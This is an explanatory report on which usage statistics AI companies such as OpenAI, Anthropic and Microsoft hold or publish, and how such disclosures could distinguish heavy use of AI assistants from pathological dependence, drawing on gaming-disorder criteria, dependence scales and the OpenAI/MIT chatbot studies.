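# Usage disclosures that could separate healthy from pathological reliance on AI assistants

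## What usage data companies hold and who could be shown it

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks given in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT; others include Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). They ask it for recipes, tax advice and computer code, and some turn to it for company or for help in a crisis.

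Some users develop a pathological dependence on AI assistants, meaning reliance marked by loss of control and by harm to their relationships, health, duties or judgment. Heavy use means only use far above the typical level, in time, messages or days. A translator who works with an assistant all day may be a heavy user and still be well. The companies that run assistants hold the most detailed records of who uses them and how, but they publish little that would help an outsider tell heavy use from pathological dependence. A usage disclosure is a statistic drawn from these records that the company publishes or gives to a regulator, an auditor or an approved researcher.

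### What an operator can and cannot see

Messages reach the operator's servers with a time attached and usually an account. A company can use the times alone to group messages into sessions (runs of activity that end after a stated period of inactivity), count the days a person returns, and see whether that person writes at four in the morning. Anthropic (2026) used hourly samples in the June edition of its Economic Index to show that requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m. and requests for recipes around 6 p.m. It also compared the active minutes of men and women, so it can measure time spent as well as messages sent. Microsoft can tell whether a person is using a phone or a desktop computer. *It's About Time*, by its researchers Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025), analyzed 37.5 million Copilot conversations. GeekWire summarized the pattern as work and technical questions on desktops during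 business hours and health questions on phones at all hours.

The data dictionary that OpenAI issued in February 2026 with its first regular dataset has columns for account details, namely country, subscription plan and the age the user declared. Other columns hold labels that a language model assigns to each sampled message, following written instructions. These labels cover the message's topic, whether it is likely to be part of someone's job, and whether the user is asking for information, getting a task done or merely expressing something. The instructions give a request to rewrite an HR complaint as an example of a work message, and a question about whether ice reduces pimples as an example of a non-work message. OpenAI tells readers to treat the labels as inferences about behaviour, since users did not supply them.

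Operators can also track one account over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) compared the messages sampled users sent in their first 28 days with those they sent in their latest 28, and found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. OpenAI published the average but not the individual histories.

A company's own safety actions may be another source of usage data. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) covers efforts to detect signs of distress, notifications to parents about a teenager's use, and a planned feature that would let adults name a contact for OpenAI to alert. Each alert presumably leaves a record that the company could count, but the update gives no counts.

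These records cover only what users do in the company's own products. A nurse on night shifts and a man who has stopped sleeping can produce the same timestamps. A user who leaves ChatGPT for a companion app, a chatbot built to act as a friend or partner, looks in OpenAI's records like someone who has cut down on chatbot use. The outcomes that make dependence pathological, such as a failing marriage or an abandoned degree, appear in the records only if the user mentions them.

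Anthropic concedes that "usage data only carries so much information", so it also surveyed Claude users in a linked study, which joins usage records to what the same people report about themselves. It matched the answers of about 9,700 users to a random sample of their own sessions, up to 20 each, from mid-May to early June 2026. The questions were about work (pay, job security and how much of the job AI could do). A linked study could also include questions about sleep or failed attempts to cut down on AI use.

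Such answers would need careful handling. Women made up only 12% of the linked sample, about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, and Anthropic dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions. Self-reports could also miss dependence, because a person whose judgment has suffered may not be able to report it. People who handed more whole tasks to Claude said they were learning at the same rate as everyone else, but Anthropic cautioned that people's skills can erode even while they report learning more.

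### Four audiences

What a disclosure can achieve depends on who receives it. For example, a company could disclose the share of adult users who wrote to its assistant between midnight and 5 a.m. on at least 20 nights last month.

The public would get a single percentage, perhaps every quarter. Journalists, parents and competitors could see whether it had risen, and a company with a bad number would be expected to explain it. But the public could not tell from the percentage why it had risen or whether the company had counted properly.

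A regulator could go further if the law allowed. It could set a single definition, so that OpenAI and Anthropic count nights the same way. It could also demand the figure by age band or product, including breakdowns the company considers trade secrets, and order changes based on what it found.

Approved researchers, whom the company or an authority has vetted, need records of individual users, with names removed, that they can compare with those users' answers about sleep, mood and control. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the 20-night users are unwell or working night shifts. An auditor has the narrower job of giving an opinion on whether the company's number is right. To do this, the auditor reruns the count from the raw records, checks a sample of the automated labels by hand, and finds out whether anyone changed the definition between quarters. The auditor might not publish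 any data.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, drew part of this distinction fairly early. CDT (2024) proposed that AI companies publish summary statistics about use in high-risk fields such as health care and education. At the time, governments' voluntary transparency commitments covered the products' capabilities, limitations and safety measures, but not their use. CDT separately proposed that companies build protected ways for researchers to study chat logs, such as data clean rooms, which are controlled computing environments where researchers can run analyses without taking the data away. Treating the two separately is sensible because a chat log can expose a person, which a percentage rarely does. But it also means that access is hardest to arrange for the people best equipped to tell heavy use from dependence.

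### What companies already publish

Regular publication of usage statistics does exist. OpenAI Signals, probably the fullest series, began in February 2026. In its launch report OpenAI (2026) promised quarterly updates in four areas: adoption over time and by age group, spread across regions, use at work, and use outside work, including for learning. Dependence is not among the announced measures. (OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of distress came out separately, in October 2025.)

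OpenAI has kept to its timetable. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) covered the first quarter, and country-by-country figures followed in August. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) came out on October 26 and covers messages up to the end of September. Its licence lets anyone reuse the data with credit. The monthly sample has grown from 100,000 messages to 1 million. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, examined all 24 files and found that, over 27 months, work-related messages fell from 51.6% of the total to 32.2%, and help with programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. Users aged 65 and over tripled their share, from 0.9% to 2.7%.

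OpenAI's data release does not cover dependence. *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), the post announcing it, concentrates on 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries. *Signals individual data* (2026), the page where the public can browse the results, has sections on overall use, work, region, age and first names.

A reader can work out very little about dependence from the figures that OpenAI defined in the first data dictionary, because each is either a share of messages or a rank. Suppose that 100 people send 1,000 messages in a month. They might send ten each, or 99 of them might send five each and one person 505. If the mix of topics is the same in both cases, the published topic shares are the same too.

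The real figures have this ambiguity. The tripled share of the over-65s could mean that many more older people took up ChatGPT, or that existing older users began to write far more. One of the published topics, self-expression, covers chitchat, relationships and personal reflection, and role play, so a reader would look there first for signs that people use ChatGPT as a companion. But shares add up to 100%, so when coding's share falls sharply, some other topic's share has to rise, even if nobody sends more messages about it.

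OpenAI's sample excludes users who declared an age under 18, refused to let the company train on their data, or deleted their accounts. It therefore misses anyone who deleted their account because ChatGPT was hurting them.

Comparable series from other companies have much the same gap. Anthropic's Economic Index, whose public dashboard is dated June 26, 2026, is mostly about jobs, but the June report includes a few facts about personal use. Personal use rises from around 35% of chat conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people seek more emotional support and ask more medical questions. These are also shares of conversations, so they cannot distinguish many people who each seek comfort once from a few who seek it every night.

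Microsoft publishes a quarterly measure of AI adoption. *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) put AI users at 17.8% of the world's working-age population in the first quarter, up from 16.3%. Microsoft's health research is a more useful model for disclosures about reliance. Richardson, Schoenegger and colleagues (2026) sorted over 500,000 health conversations with Copilot from January 2026 into 12 kinds of intent, and checked the automated labels against those of human experts. They also identified whom each question was about. Any count of troubled users would need that step, since a person who describes suicidal thoughts to an assistant may be asking how to help a friend.

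### Counting cases

Prevalence is the share of users with a condition in a given period. If 100 of an assistant's 10,000 users are pathologically dependent, the prevalence of dependence is 1%. Incidence is the rate at which new cases begin. If 20 of the other 9,900 users become dependent over the next month, incidence is about 0.2% a month. If 20 dependent users also recover that month, prevalence stays at 1%, and readers who saw only prevalence would miss the new cases.

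A percentile is the level below which a given share of users falls. If the 10,000 users are ranked by weekly hours, the 99th percentile is the level with 9,900 users below it. The other 100 are the heaviest users, and they need not include any of the 100 who are dependent.

A classifier is an automated system that labels conversations. Suppose that the company's classifier looks for signs of dependence, and that the company flags every user who has at least one labelled conversation. The result might be this:

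| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the classifier catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves unflagged, here 9,702 of 9,900, or 98%. Precision, the share of flagged users who are real cases, is only 80 of 278, or about 29%. Seven in ten flagged users are not dependent, because unaffected users are so numerous that wrongly flagging 2% of them produces 198 false positives, compared with 80 true ones.

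If the company published the flagged share as its estimate of prevalence, the figure would be 2.8%, nearly three times the true share. It would also misstate the trend, because the error isn't constant. If the number of dependent users doubled to 200 and the classifier stayed the same, the flagged count would rise by only 28%, from 278 to 356. If the number of dependent users instead stayed at 100 and a software update lowered the classifier's specificity from 98% to 97%, the flagged count would rise to 377. Anyone following the published figure would think the second change was worse, although only the classifier had changed.

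A usage figure can thus change without any change in harm, and topic shares or average message counts might barely change even if harm doubled. Which figures would change if assistants were harming more of their users?

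## Healthy reliance, heavy use and pathological dependence

Whether reliance on an AI assistant is healthy or pathological depends on what it means for an assistant to harm someone, and psychiatry has no agreed diagnosis for such harm. Researchers have mostly worked from the nearest recognized condition, gaming disorder.

### Criteria borrowed from gaming

The World Health Organization (WHO) includes gaming disorder in its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11). According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a person with the disorder has impaired control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and keeps playing or plays more despite bad consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair the person's family life, education, work or another important area, normally for at least 12 months. The definition doesn't set a minimum number of hours or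 require withdrawal, the distress a person feels on having to stop, although many questionnaires count it.

Applied to assistants instead of games, this test requires both loss of control and harm for use to count as pathological dependence. Someone who relies on an assistant every day, but could cut down and is no worse off for using it, has a healthy reliance. Heavy use can occur with either healthy reliance or pathological dependence.

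The evidence that heavy use can occur without harm also began with research on computing and games. In *Differentiating Computer-related Addictions And High Engagement*, Charlton and Danforth (2004) reviewed two studies based on factor analysis, which groups questionnaire items that people tend to answer alike. Items about euphoria, constantly thinking about the activity (salience) and needing more and more of it (tolerance) appeared to indicate high engagement, meaning deep but non-pathological involvement. Items about conflict with other people or oneself, relapse, withdrawal and lost opportunities formed a separate group, which they called addiction. In *Distinguishing addiction and high engagement in the context of online game playing* (2007), they drew the same distinction from the answers of 442 players.

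Later researchers call the signs of addiction core criteria and the signs of engagement peripheral ones. *Core and Peripheral Criteria of Video Game Addiction* explains that high engagement and addiction can therefore each occur without the other. *Gaming addiction, problematic gaming and engaged gaming* sorts players by four core and three peripheral criteria. Players who meet all four core criteria count as addicted. Those who meet two or three core criteria and no peripheral ones are problem gamers, and those who meet all the peripheral criteria and at most one core criterion are engaged. Such cut-offs are rough. Taken literally, the rule puts a player with three core criteria and one peripheral criterion in the leftover group, alongside people who do not play at all.

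Hours of use are a weak guide to whether reliance is healthy. Ballou and Van Rooij (2021), in *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming*, surveyed 424 Dutch and Flemish gamers who played for an average of 23 hours a week. They found no meaningful relationship between weekly playing time and well-being, but scores on gaming disorder scales were related to well-being. Across 972 ways of running the analysis, a player one standard deviation higher on a scale typically scored about 0.39 of a standard deviation lower on well-being. *Predicting Video Game Addiction Through the Dimensions of Consumer Video Game Engagement*, however, reports that the addicted players in Charlton and Danforth's research played for twice as many hours a week as the highly engaged ones. Both findings can be true, since groups may differ in their average hours even when hours are a poor indicator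 of an individual player's well-being.

Some criteria are also hard to classify. In Ballou and Van Rooij's data, escapism predicted low well-being better than any other item, though most researchers class it as peripheral. Ballou and Van Rooij suspected that the item measured whether a player had problems to escape from, not whether gaming had caused any. The same doubt applies to any question about turning to a chatbot when anxious.

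### What the questionnaires measure

Psychologists have since produced questionnaires about chatbot use, in which people rate how far they agree with statements about themselves. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, from 2024, has items on absorption, opening a chatbot unintentionally, losing sleep and hiding how much one uses it. The Affective Dependence Scale measures emotional need. It began as a general measure of emotional dependence, and some of its statements, such as "When an AI chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness", fit a program badly. Newer scales of AI dependence and AI addiction cover anxiety when no chatbot is available, failed attempts to cut down, and damage to relationships.

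Most of these scales mix core criteria with peripheral ones, so a person who is absorbed by a chatbot and often thinks about it can score fairly high without reporting any harm. This affects the later evidence because studies comparing people's ChatGPT use with their well-being used the first two scales.

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, compared the scales with what young people say about themselves. In the summer of 2025, they surveyed 290 people in the United States, aged 18 to 25, who used a chatbot at least once a week. They found participants through a newsletter for interns and through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants described AI dependence in their own words, said whether they felt dependent, and then answered items from the existing scales. Seventy-four of the 290 agreed, somewhat or strongly,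 that they were dependent.

The researchers counted a difference between the two groups only if it was large (more than 0.7 of a standard deviation) and remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Frequency of chatbot use met both criteria. The typical self-described dependent user turned to a chatbot several times a day, and the typical other user several times a week. The correlation between frequency and self-rated dependence was 0.53. Change in use also met both criteria, with a correlation of 0.35. Dependent users said their use had "increased a lot", while others said it had increased a little. Session length did not meet the criteria, as its correlation was only 0.17 and the median answer was the same in both groups.

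Several of the scales' statements separated the two groups, with correlations of up to 0.50. But on average, even the 74 who called themselves dependent disagreed with the statements meant to detect dependence. The table gives the median answers to some of these statements, where 1 is the strongest disagreement. The first three separated the groups, and the last three did not.

| Statement (shortened) | What it tests | Scale runs to | Self-described dependent | Others |
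|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes fully absorbed when using a chatbot | Engagement | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Always needs chatbots to be available | Emotional need | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Feels anxious or upset when unable to use one | Withdrawal | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Has tried and failed to spend less time on them | Loss of control | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Has damaged relationships through use | Harm to relationships | 4 | 1 | 1 |
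| Loses sleep through excessive use | Harm to health | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Milton and colleagues concluded that the scales do not match young people's experience and that better ones should start from users' own accounts. It is also possible that most of the 74 were not pathologically dependent. They used chatbots often and felt they relied on them, but the typical member of the group reported no loss of control and none of the listed harms. A person deciding whether she is dependent probably thinks first of how often she uses chatbots, and participants named chronic use as part of what dependence means. Some of the 0.53 result for frequency may therefore reflect how people understand the word "dependence".

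Yet the written answers describe harms that no statement on the scales covers and that a question about lost sleep would not detect. A programmer noticed their coding skills beginning to decline as reviewing code replaced writing it. A student relied completely on AI to pass a mathematics class. Another participant felt unable to make a decision without talking to a chatbot first.

### Is "AI addiction" a label for ordinary habits?

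Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, reject the idea of ChatGPT addiction. They argue that researchers have applied criteria from recognized addictions to a popular tool and found high scores, without enough evidence that users suffer bad consequences or cannot function. People will use a new technology often and become strongly attached to it if they find it useful, and counting that as a symptom would also make most people's use of email look like an addiction.

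Scales that score absorption will label enthusiasts as addicted. People also readily accept the label. To Vima reported a study of 824 adults in which researchers nudged Instagram users to think of frequent use as addictive, and many with no real symptoms then called themselves addicted. False labels can do harm, since a company anxious to reduce its count of "addicted" users might limit everyone's hours, including those of people who need the assistant for work.

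But thin evidence of impairment doesn't mean there is none. The low medians in the young adults study don't rule it out, because with a median of 1 among 74 people, up to 36 could have given a higher answer. Even if only one in a thousand of ChatGPT's more than 1 billion users were pathologically dependent, that would be over a million people. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) summarizes research by Karen Shen and her colleagues, who argue that the design of chatbots could be partly to blame for addiction.

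The objection applies most strongly to the word "addiction" and to total scores that combine enthusiasm with harm. It applies much less to separate questions about whether users have tried and failed to cut down, or whether their work has suffered. A company could publish the answers to both questions without diagnosing anyone.

### Emotional, cognitive and practical dependence

People can depend on an assistant emotionally, cognitively or practically, and the signs differ. Emotional dependence means needing it in order to feel calm, wanted or less alone. OpenAI has a category for such conversations, called emotional reliance. Cognitive dependence means handing over decisions or skills until one can no longer manage them. Practical dependence resembles a blind person's dependence on a screen reader, software that reads a display aloud. Losing the tool would cause serious difficulty, but using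 it does no harm. Milton and colleagues meant this kind of dependence when they reminded participants that people "depend" on glasses.

Withdrawal cannot distinguish healthy reliance, heavy use and pathological dependence. A blind person whose screen reader fails will be anxious and upset, and would agree with the withdrawal statement in the table. Dependence is pathological only if the use itself caused a loss that seriously harms the person. Someone who has forgotten long division because of calculators is rarely worse off, but a programmer who can no longer spot bad code may be unable to do the job.

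Using a chatbot as a companion is not evidence of emotional dependence, though companionship is where people most expect to find it. The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, while around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. If about 7% lack such a friendship, at least 26% of respondents have both the friendship and the AI companion, which is nearly four in five of the companion users. Most companion users therefore have someone besides the chatbot, although a young person with a good friend can still be unable to stop using it.

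Companion users reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI companionship changes their social lives, or whether something else explains the link. Loneliness may also be a poor sign of dependence. The American broadcaster KRDO quoted Kashyap Rajesh, a student who consulted on a report about young people's AI use, as saying that feeling like a burden to others predicts dependent use, while loneliness and number of friends barely do.

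Attachment is common among American users of AI companions, but few prefer them to people. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* describes a survey in which 24% of these users said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot, while 36% would not miss it at all. Only 11% would rather talk to their AI companion than to friends or family. It would be sensible to ask that 11% about control and harm, since preferring AI does not in itself mean that a user has lost control or been harmed.

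An assistant can also replace contact with other people when its user isn't attached to it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Of the participants, 84.4% most often used AI for productivity. Those who gave it up for 14 days became less lonely than the one-day group (estimated effect −0.10), met more people in person and spent more time socializing. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (−0.16). In written answers, participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to an assistant.

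The participants knew whether they had given up AI, which may have influenced their answers about loneliness. Even so, the experiment gives better evidence of cause than Gallup's survey. The participants had shown that they could stop using AI, so they were not pathologically dependent by the two-part test, yet their ordinary use seems to have left them with somewhat less company. A count of dependent users would leave out this harm.

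### Four cases

The following users are invented.

A woman with a spinal injury cannot use her hands, so she runs her email, shopping and job by speaking to an AI assistant for about five hours a day. If the service went down, she would be distressed and unable to work, and she would score highly on any question about needing it. Her dependence is still practical and healthy, because the assistant lets her do more and does not impair her life. Her log would show 35 hours of use a week and perhaps many routine errands, but not what her week would be like without the assistant. It would show her injury only if she had mentioned it.

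A novelist works through his plot with an assistant for six hours at a stretch, loses track of time, and thinks about the book when he should be thinking about other things. These are peripheral criteria for dependence. Control matters more, and he has it, because he stops when his children come home and left the assistant alone for a month after delivering the manuscript. A log could help by showing that month's gap, although he might have used a competitor's product during it. If he instead kept writing when he should be collecting his children, and had broken several promises to stop, he would be dependent, but his six-hour sessions would look the same in the log.

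A widower talks to an assistant about his wife every night. When he started a year ago, he rarely left the house. He now has lunch with friends twice a week, partly because the conversations made it easier to talk about her. The question is whether the assistant has displaced other people, and he sees more of them than he did before. He may still be lonelier than most men his age, so a survey like Gallup's would count him as evidence of the link between AI companionship and loneliness. The company's records would contain a year of emotional late-night conversations, but would include the lunches only if he mentioned them.

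The last user is a student who spends 20 minutes a day with an assistant, in a dozen short visits. She asks it which module to take, whether to reply to a friend, or what to eat. She has tried to decide such things alone and cannot, and she missed a deadline for choosing a course because the service was down. She has lost control and her judgment is impaired, so she is pathologically dependent. A strict copy of the gaming definition might exclude her, because 20 minutes a day hardly takes precedence over her other activities and because her symptoms would normally need to have lasted a year. Hours matter more in gaming because the harm comes largely from what the player neglects, whereas an assistant can weaken a person's judgment in very little time.

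Her log would show many short visits spread through the day, in line with the frequency result among young adults, and a classifier could pick out requests to make small decisions for her. But the log could not distinguish her from a classmate who asks the same questions for fun and ignores the answers. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask them both what happens when the assistant is unavailable. She would also rank last of the four by time spent, so a company looking for dependence among its heaviest users would examine the other three first.

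## How use is spread across users

Which users rank as the heaviest depends on how a company measures use. One person may lead in sessions, another in minutes and a third in messages.

### Sessions, minutes and messages

Suppose a woman writes to an assistant at 8:00, 8:10, 8:50 and 9:35 one evening. A company that ends a session after 30 minutes of inactivity will record three sessions. If it measures each from the first message to the last, they add up to 10 minutes, because two of them contain only one message each. With a one-hour cut-off, the same evening becomes one session of 95 minutes. Either figure could be closer to the truth, since she may have spent the gaps reading the replies or putting her children to bed.

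A web session conventionally ends after 30 minutes of inactivity, but that cut-off has no special meaning for assistants. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) measured how soon people did anything else on the web after their last exchange with an AI. They did so within five minutes in 21.8% of sessions, within 30 minutes in 39.7% and within an hour in 50.5%. The share rose steadily, with no break at 30 minutes. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used a one-hour gap for ChatGPT and found that the number of sessions varied moderately with the threshold.

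Comparisons between groups seem to hold up better than the counts themselves. In a field experiment, *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) found that a chatbot with a "relational" persona drew 7.3% more sessions with a 60-minute cut-off and 7.1% more with a 90-minute one. A company that published session figures would therefore need to state its cut-off and keep it fixed, and could usefully give results for two. (Britain's gambling regulator, which collects figures on long online slots sessions, has an easier job, because a player who is still spinning is plainly still there.)

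Counting messages avoids the cut-off, but it gives a one-word reply the same weight as a page of typing. Speech makes this worse, because people tend to ask aloud in several messages what they would have typed in one. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, therefore used one rule to estimate time for both typed and spoken conversations. They counted the time between two messages if the second came within a minute of the first, and 15 seconds otherwise. By this rule, the woman's evening lasted a minute or two. The rule tended to underestimate the length of voice conversations, which they could check against the real length. It probably undercounts typing by more, because it ignores the time spent composing a long message.

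Agents, assistants that work through a task on their own, can add hours of use when nobody is present. A programmer might spend two minutes giving an agent a job at six, then go out to dinner while it runs until nine. Agents also send requests in fast, parallel bursts. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) found a time cut-off alone unreliable for such traffic and grouped requests by whether they continued the same subject, with a limit of 10 minutes between them. This is a sensible way to reconstruct the agent's work, but it doesn't measure the person's attention. For a disclosure about dependence, a company should count only what the user typed, said or approved, and report the agents' running time separately.

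Removing automated traffic after the fact is riskier, because the filter can remove people too. WildChat is a public collection of conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) excluded WildChat internet addresses that had more than 161 conversations or appeared in too many places or languages, since these were probably shared networks. This removed under 0.2% of the addresses but about a fifth of the conversations. The filter suited a study of typical individuals, but the data covered more than two years, so the limit would also have excluded a person who started two conversations a week throughout. A company that filtered its records this way before publishing percentiles would remove the heavy users that the percentiles were meant to show.

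Accounts don't match people exactly either. A man who spends two hours a day on a work account and two on a personal one looks like two moderate users, while a family that shares a login looks like one heavy user. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) tried to correct for this in an earlier release of WildChat by merging addresses in the same area that had sent very similar prompts. This reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users. Operators can identify users more accurately with logins, but if someone uses ChatGPT at work and Claude at home, each company still counts them as a separate user.

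Finally, the company must choose whom to rank and over what period. If 10,000 people use a service in a month but only 2,000 use it on a given day, the top 1% contains 100 people by the monthly count and 20 by the daily count. Averages over active days can also mislead. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) ranked the users of a medical records tool by tasks per active day and called the top fifth power users. Of these 527 people, 64 had used the tool on only one day. To measure dependence, it would be better to average over every day of the month, including days without use.

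### Two services with the same average

Two hypothetical services both average 20 minutes of use per user per day. The top 1% of users average 100 minutes in service A and 10 hours (600 minutes) in service B. The top share is the fraction of all time that comes from this group. It equals 0.01 times the group's average, divided by the average for all users, which gives 0.01 × 100 ÷ 20 = 5% for A and 0.01 × 600 ÷ 20 = 30% for B.

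The overall averages match because the other 99% of users spend about five minutes a day less in B than in A. The mean would not reveal a problem, and the median (the level that half of users exceed) would show at most that B's ordinary users are a little less keen.

The 99th percentile may not reveal the difference either, because it can lie far below the average of the users above it. Suppose that use rises evenly through the top 1%, from 90 to 110 minutes in A and from 90 minutes to 18.5 hours in B. The two services then have the same mean and the same 99th percentile:

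| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, all users | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Mean, lower 99% | 19.2 minutes | 14.1 minutes |
| 99th percentile | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 99.9th percentile | 108 minutes | 16.8 hours |
| Mean, top 1% | 100 minutes | 10 hours |
| Top 1%'s share of all time | 5% | 30% |

The 99.9th percentile separates them, and on a service with a billion users, a million people lie above it. If that figure were nearly 17 hours a day, the company would have to check whether it had counted agents or shared accounts, because few people can keep that up. Minnesota has already included percentiles of use in a law on social media.

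Use of real services is often spread very unevenly across users. In Microsoft's records of Bing Copilot, Hicke and Tomlinson found that most people were active on few days, while a long tail of users returned repeatedly. In the medical records tool, the top fifth of users accounted for 59% of tasks. The skew is more extreme in WildChat, where Gupta and colleagues found that 2% of the people who used it to generate fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When they counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share of the whole collection fell from 34% to 7.1%.

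None of this shows that the heaviest users are in trouble. The most active Copilot users did more complex and more professional work than other users, and clinicians who search records all day are presumably treating patients. The fiction writers are harder to judge because some requested versions of the same story for months, which might be compulsion, a hobby or dissatisfaction with the results. Gupta and colleagues think many enjoyed the variations, but they had no way to ask the users.

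### The OpenAI and MIT studies

In late 2024, OpenAI compared heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to the assistant aloud, with a random sample of other voice users. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any day counted as a heavy user for the rest of the study. OpenAI used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for affective cues, which are signs of emotion such as a user seeking comfort or the assistant calling someone "sweetie". It also surveyed users through a pop-up and received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from heavy users.

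The two groups gave similar survey answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed, but only a minority of each group called it a friend. The groups differed more in their conversations. Every classifier detected cues more often among heavy users, and a few, including the one for pet names, detected them more than twice as often.

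Phang and colleagues then ranked the roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English by how many of their conversations contained each cue. For most cues, the majority of these users had almost no such conversations. Cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people in more than half of conversations. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab warn in their joint summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), that effects on such a small group may disappear in platform-wide averages.

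The tenth is about 600 people from an already extreme group, so the finding does not show that a tenth of ChatGPT's users are emotionally attached to it. The users were ranked by cues, so those at the top are not necessarily the ones who spent the most hours. Someone could enter the study after a single day of heavy talking, but a person who only typed could never enter it, however much they used ChatGPT. The classifiers were also more likely to wrongly flag long conversations, because one flagged message marked the whole conversation. When the researchers corrected for this in data from their second study, the pattern remained but the heaviest users' scores fell somewhat.

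In the second study, a randomized trial titled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 completed the trial. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to type, talk to a warm and expressive ChatGPT voice, or talk to a formal and neutral one. They also randomly assigned each participant to receive a personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for), an impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped technology), or no topic. These combinations made nine groups of about 109 people.

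Participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes. Most did little more than the minimum, and the average was 5.32 minutes a day. The lightest user averaged about one minute and the heaviest about 28.

Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialized less with other people, and scored higher for emotional dependence on the chatbot and for problematic use, even after Fang and colleagues controlled for their starting scores. Phang and colleagues divided the participants into tenths by total time and found that in the heaviest tenths, socializing fell while dependence and problematic use rose, all by statistically significant amounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions the link between emotional dependence and high use in its discussion of users at risk.

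The trial cannot show whether longer use causes dependence, because nobody assigned participants to 5 or 25 minutes of use. Participants who socialized less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), so some of the isolation came first. Adjusting for starting scores would not rule out the effects of later events. For example, a participant who lost a job in the second week might have talked to the chatbot more and seen colleagues less, without either change causing the other. The link between time spent and the change in socializing was also modest, with a correlation of −0.217, so time spent accounted for less than 5% of the variation between participants.

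Self-selection is a serious possibility here. In ordinary use of ChatGPT, most affective cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in typed ones. But in the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, typed conversations had more cues overall. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional contact choose to talk instead of type. These people may also choose to spend longer with ChatGPT.

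Participants randomly assigned to the expressive voice spent 6.16 minutes a day, those assigned to the neutral voice 5.56, and those assigned to text 4.35. Even if the time rule undercounted typing, the two voices differed only in manner, so a company's design choices can probably affect how long people stay. The trial is less clear about well-being. For the same amount of use, people in the voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but this comparison adjusts for use, which the voice itself had changed. That adjustment weakens the causal evidence that randomization provides. The advantage also faded with longer daily use, and long use of the neutral voice was associated with less socializing than long use of text.

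Surprisingly, people given personal topics ended up less dependent than those with no set topic, though slightly lonelier. Among those who used ChatGPT longest, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. Fang and colleagues suggest that some of these users may have come to rely on the chatbot for decisions and problem-solving, like the student who could not choose a course without asking. A company that looked for dependence only in emotional conversations might miss these users.

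The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the small overall fall in both loneliness and socializing might have been seasonal. Its heaviest user spent less than half an hour a day with the chatbot, so the trial is not a sound basis for claims about people who spend three hours.

### What later studies found

Research from 2026 is mixed on whether the amount of use matters. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. This agrees with the 2025 trial but has the same weakness. The answers about chatbots and about company came from the same survey, so a lonely year could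 explain both the heavier chatbot use and the reduced time with people. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also did not take the second survey.

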